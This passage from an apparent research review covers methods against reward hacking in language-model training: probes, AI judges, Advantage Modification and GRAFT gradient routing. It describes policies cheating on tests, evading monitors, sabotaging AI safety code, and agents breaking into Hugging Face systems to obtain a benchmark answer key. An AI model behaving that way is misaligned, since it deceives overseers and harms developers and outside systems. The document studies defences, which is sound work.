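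Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the exact cheat, taken from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the policy did not hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking on new seeds, but there the policy had begun to evade it. Few developers could afford to run all their training twice to build such a probe.

The team then applied these findings to the other two environments. They lowered the monitor's cutoff so that it caught more cheating, added easier problems, and used a stronger judge or, for probes, screening.

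| Environment | Monitor | Change in hacking rate against no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole. The judge did so with no loss of performance, so the study's general conclusion about lost performance seems slightly too strong for this environment. The probe was less efficient. At its chosen cutoff, it flagged 75% of the cheats in a test set but also 48% of the acceptable responses, so screening may have discarded a lot of useful data.

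In the biography environment, the judge almost eliminated hacking, but the accuracy score reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when training had no loophole. The probe caught 68% of the cheats in its test set but only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

### What else a model learns from cheating

Another reason to penalise cheating is that a model that learns to cheat in training may also misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible reward hacks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code for AI safety research.

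Penalising the hacks reduced this wider misbehaviour, whether the penalty came from a general preference model or from a classifier built to detect hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that this may be hard to do reliably when hacks are difficult to detect. They also found that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour even though the model kept hacking. This result suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from the model learning that it is doing something forbidden, and the model could still learn this if a penalty misses many cheats.

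### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang also tried to detect cheating without any examples of it. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about coding, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the task properly. Using 60 of the pairs, they averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences, which gave a "shortcut" direction d. A rollout with activations h gets the score

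s = h · d

and z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the average for its group. (The paper describes h as coming from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every rollout in a group the same score, so it presumably comes from the response.)

The method, called Advantage Modification, changes the reward r only when z is positive. It has two versions:

subtracting: r′ = r − α · z

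multiplying: r′ = r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z))

GRPO then computes the advantages from r′. Despite its name, the method applies a penalty to the reward, using an activation score as the monitor. The next table shows the results with α = 2. "Cheated" is the share of test responses that cheated when the model could edit the tests, and "solved" is the model's success rate when it could not edit them.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Solved |
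|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplying version recovered most of the lost ability and did somewhat better than the judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku given a general description of hacking. It also worked on Qwen3-8B, where cheating fell from 75.2% to 16.0%, but the researchers didn't test a judge there. Even in the best results, a sixth to a quarter of responses still involved cheating.

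The reward values explain much of the difference between the versions. A successful cheat earns 3.5 and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. For a cheat with z = 1, subtracting the penalty leaves 1.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns, while multiplying gives about −1.6. With α = 1, multiplying would leave about 0.9, also more than an honest failure earns, and Phi-4-mini cheated 84.0% of the time in that setting. The size of the penalty mattered here at least as much as the choice between subtraction and multiplication.

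At α = 2, the multiplying version also removes all the reward from a correct, honest solution whose score is barely above average. This did little harm in practice. When training had no loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

The direction hardly changed during training, which is encouraging, but the test was short, with only 200 steps on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports a related result for a monitor built from an earlier checkpoint of a coding model, again without examples of the model's own hacking. The monitor still detected hacking in a later checkpoint, and using it to guide training reduced hacking and increased honest successes.

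### Confining what the model learns from cheating

All these methods either discard a flagged rollout or change its reward, so a cheat that avoids the flag has an advantage over one that doesn't. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which leaves the reward unchanged. The model still learns from detected cheats, but only in a set of parameters that is later removed.

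The method adds two groups of new neurons to every layer of a frozen model. One is the "retain" adapter and the other the "forget" adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The policy samples rollouts with both adapters switched on.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag a rollout, the update changes both adapters.
3. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.
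4. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains by itself on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, so that it learns to work without the other.
5. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and return a program with its own test. It could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. When detected cheating was penalised, the model stopped using that method entirely but cheated in another way, which the monitor missed, on about 26% of rollouts, whatever the size of the penalty.

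With GRAFT, the policy used the detected cheat on up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind dropped to nearly zero. On a version of the task with no loophole, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, matching the best alternatives. When updates from all rollouts went to both adapters, deleting one still left cheating at about 22%, so deleting an adapter was not enough without the routing.

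The undetected cheats never became common in this experiment. Ward and colleagues think one reason is that the detected cheat kept earning reward during training, so the policy had little to gain from finding another. That can't be the full explanation, because in some of their smaller environments the policy used undetected cheats throughout training and GRAFT still reduced them. They suggest that the forget adapter may absorb what different cheats have in common, but they call their evidence for this weak.

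Another experiment used no reinforcement learning. Instead, Qwen3-32B learned to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it never did, whereas the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. Without such a prompt, most methods had low cheating rates, and GRAFT was not clearly better than the others. Each method had one training run and was tested on 99 tasks.

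GRAFT is a promising answer to the weakness of penalties, but the two were compared under conditions that favour GRAFT. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, and they didn't measure how common such cases are. Their reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors, not judge models, and they acknowledge that the tests cover only small models.

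Models trained with GRAFT often solved fewer problems than models trained with a penalty. If the policy cheats on every rollout, it produces no honest solutions for the retain adapter to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Cheating can survive if the undetected cheats have little in common with the detected ones. Developers could combine the two methods, using a reliable monitor for penalties and a weaker one to decide where the updates go.

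### Cheating by frontier models

Developers have not solved this problem in their most capable models. Ward and colleagues point out that model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show recent frontier models hacking their rewards. Wong and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. One suggested explanation is unchecked reward hacking.

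Different training designs can cause a model to cheat, so the cheating alone isn't enough to identify which one did. The penalty may have been too small, the model may have learned to avoid the monitor, or the training may have included no penalty for that kind of cheating.
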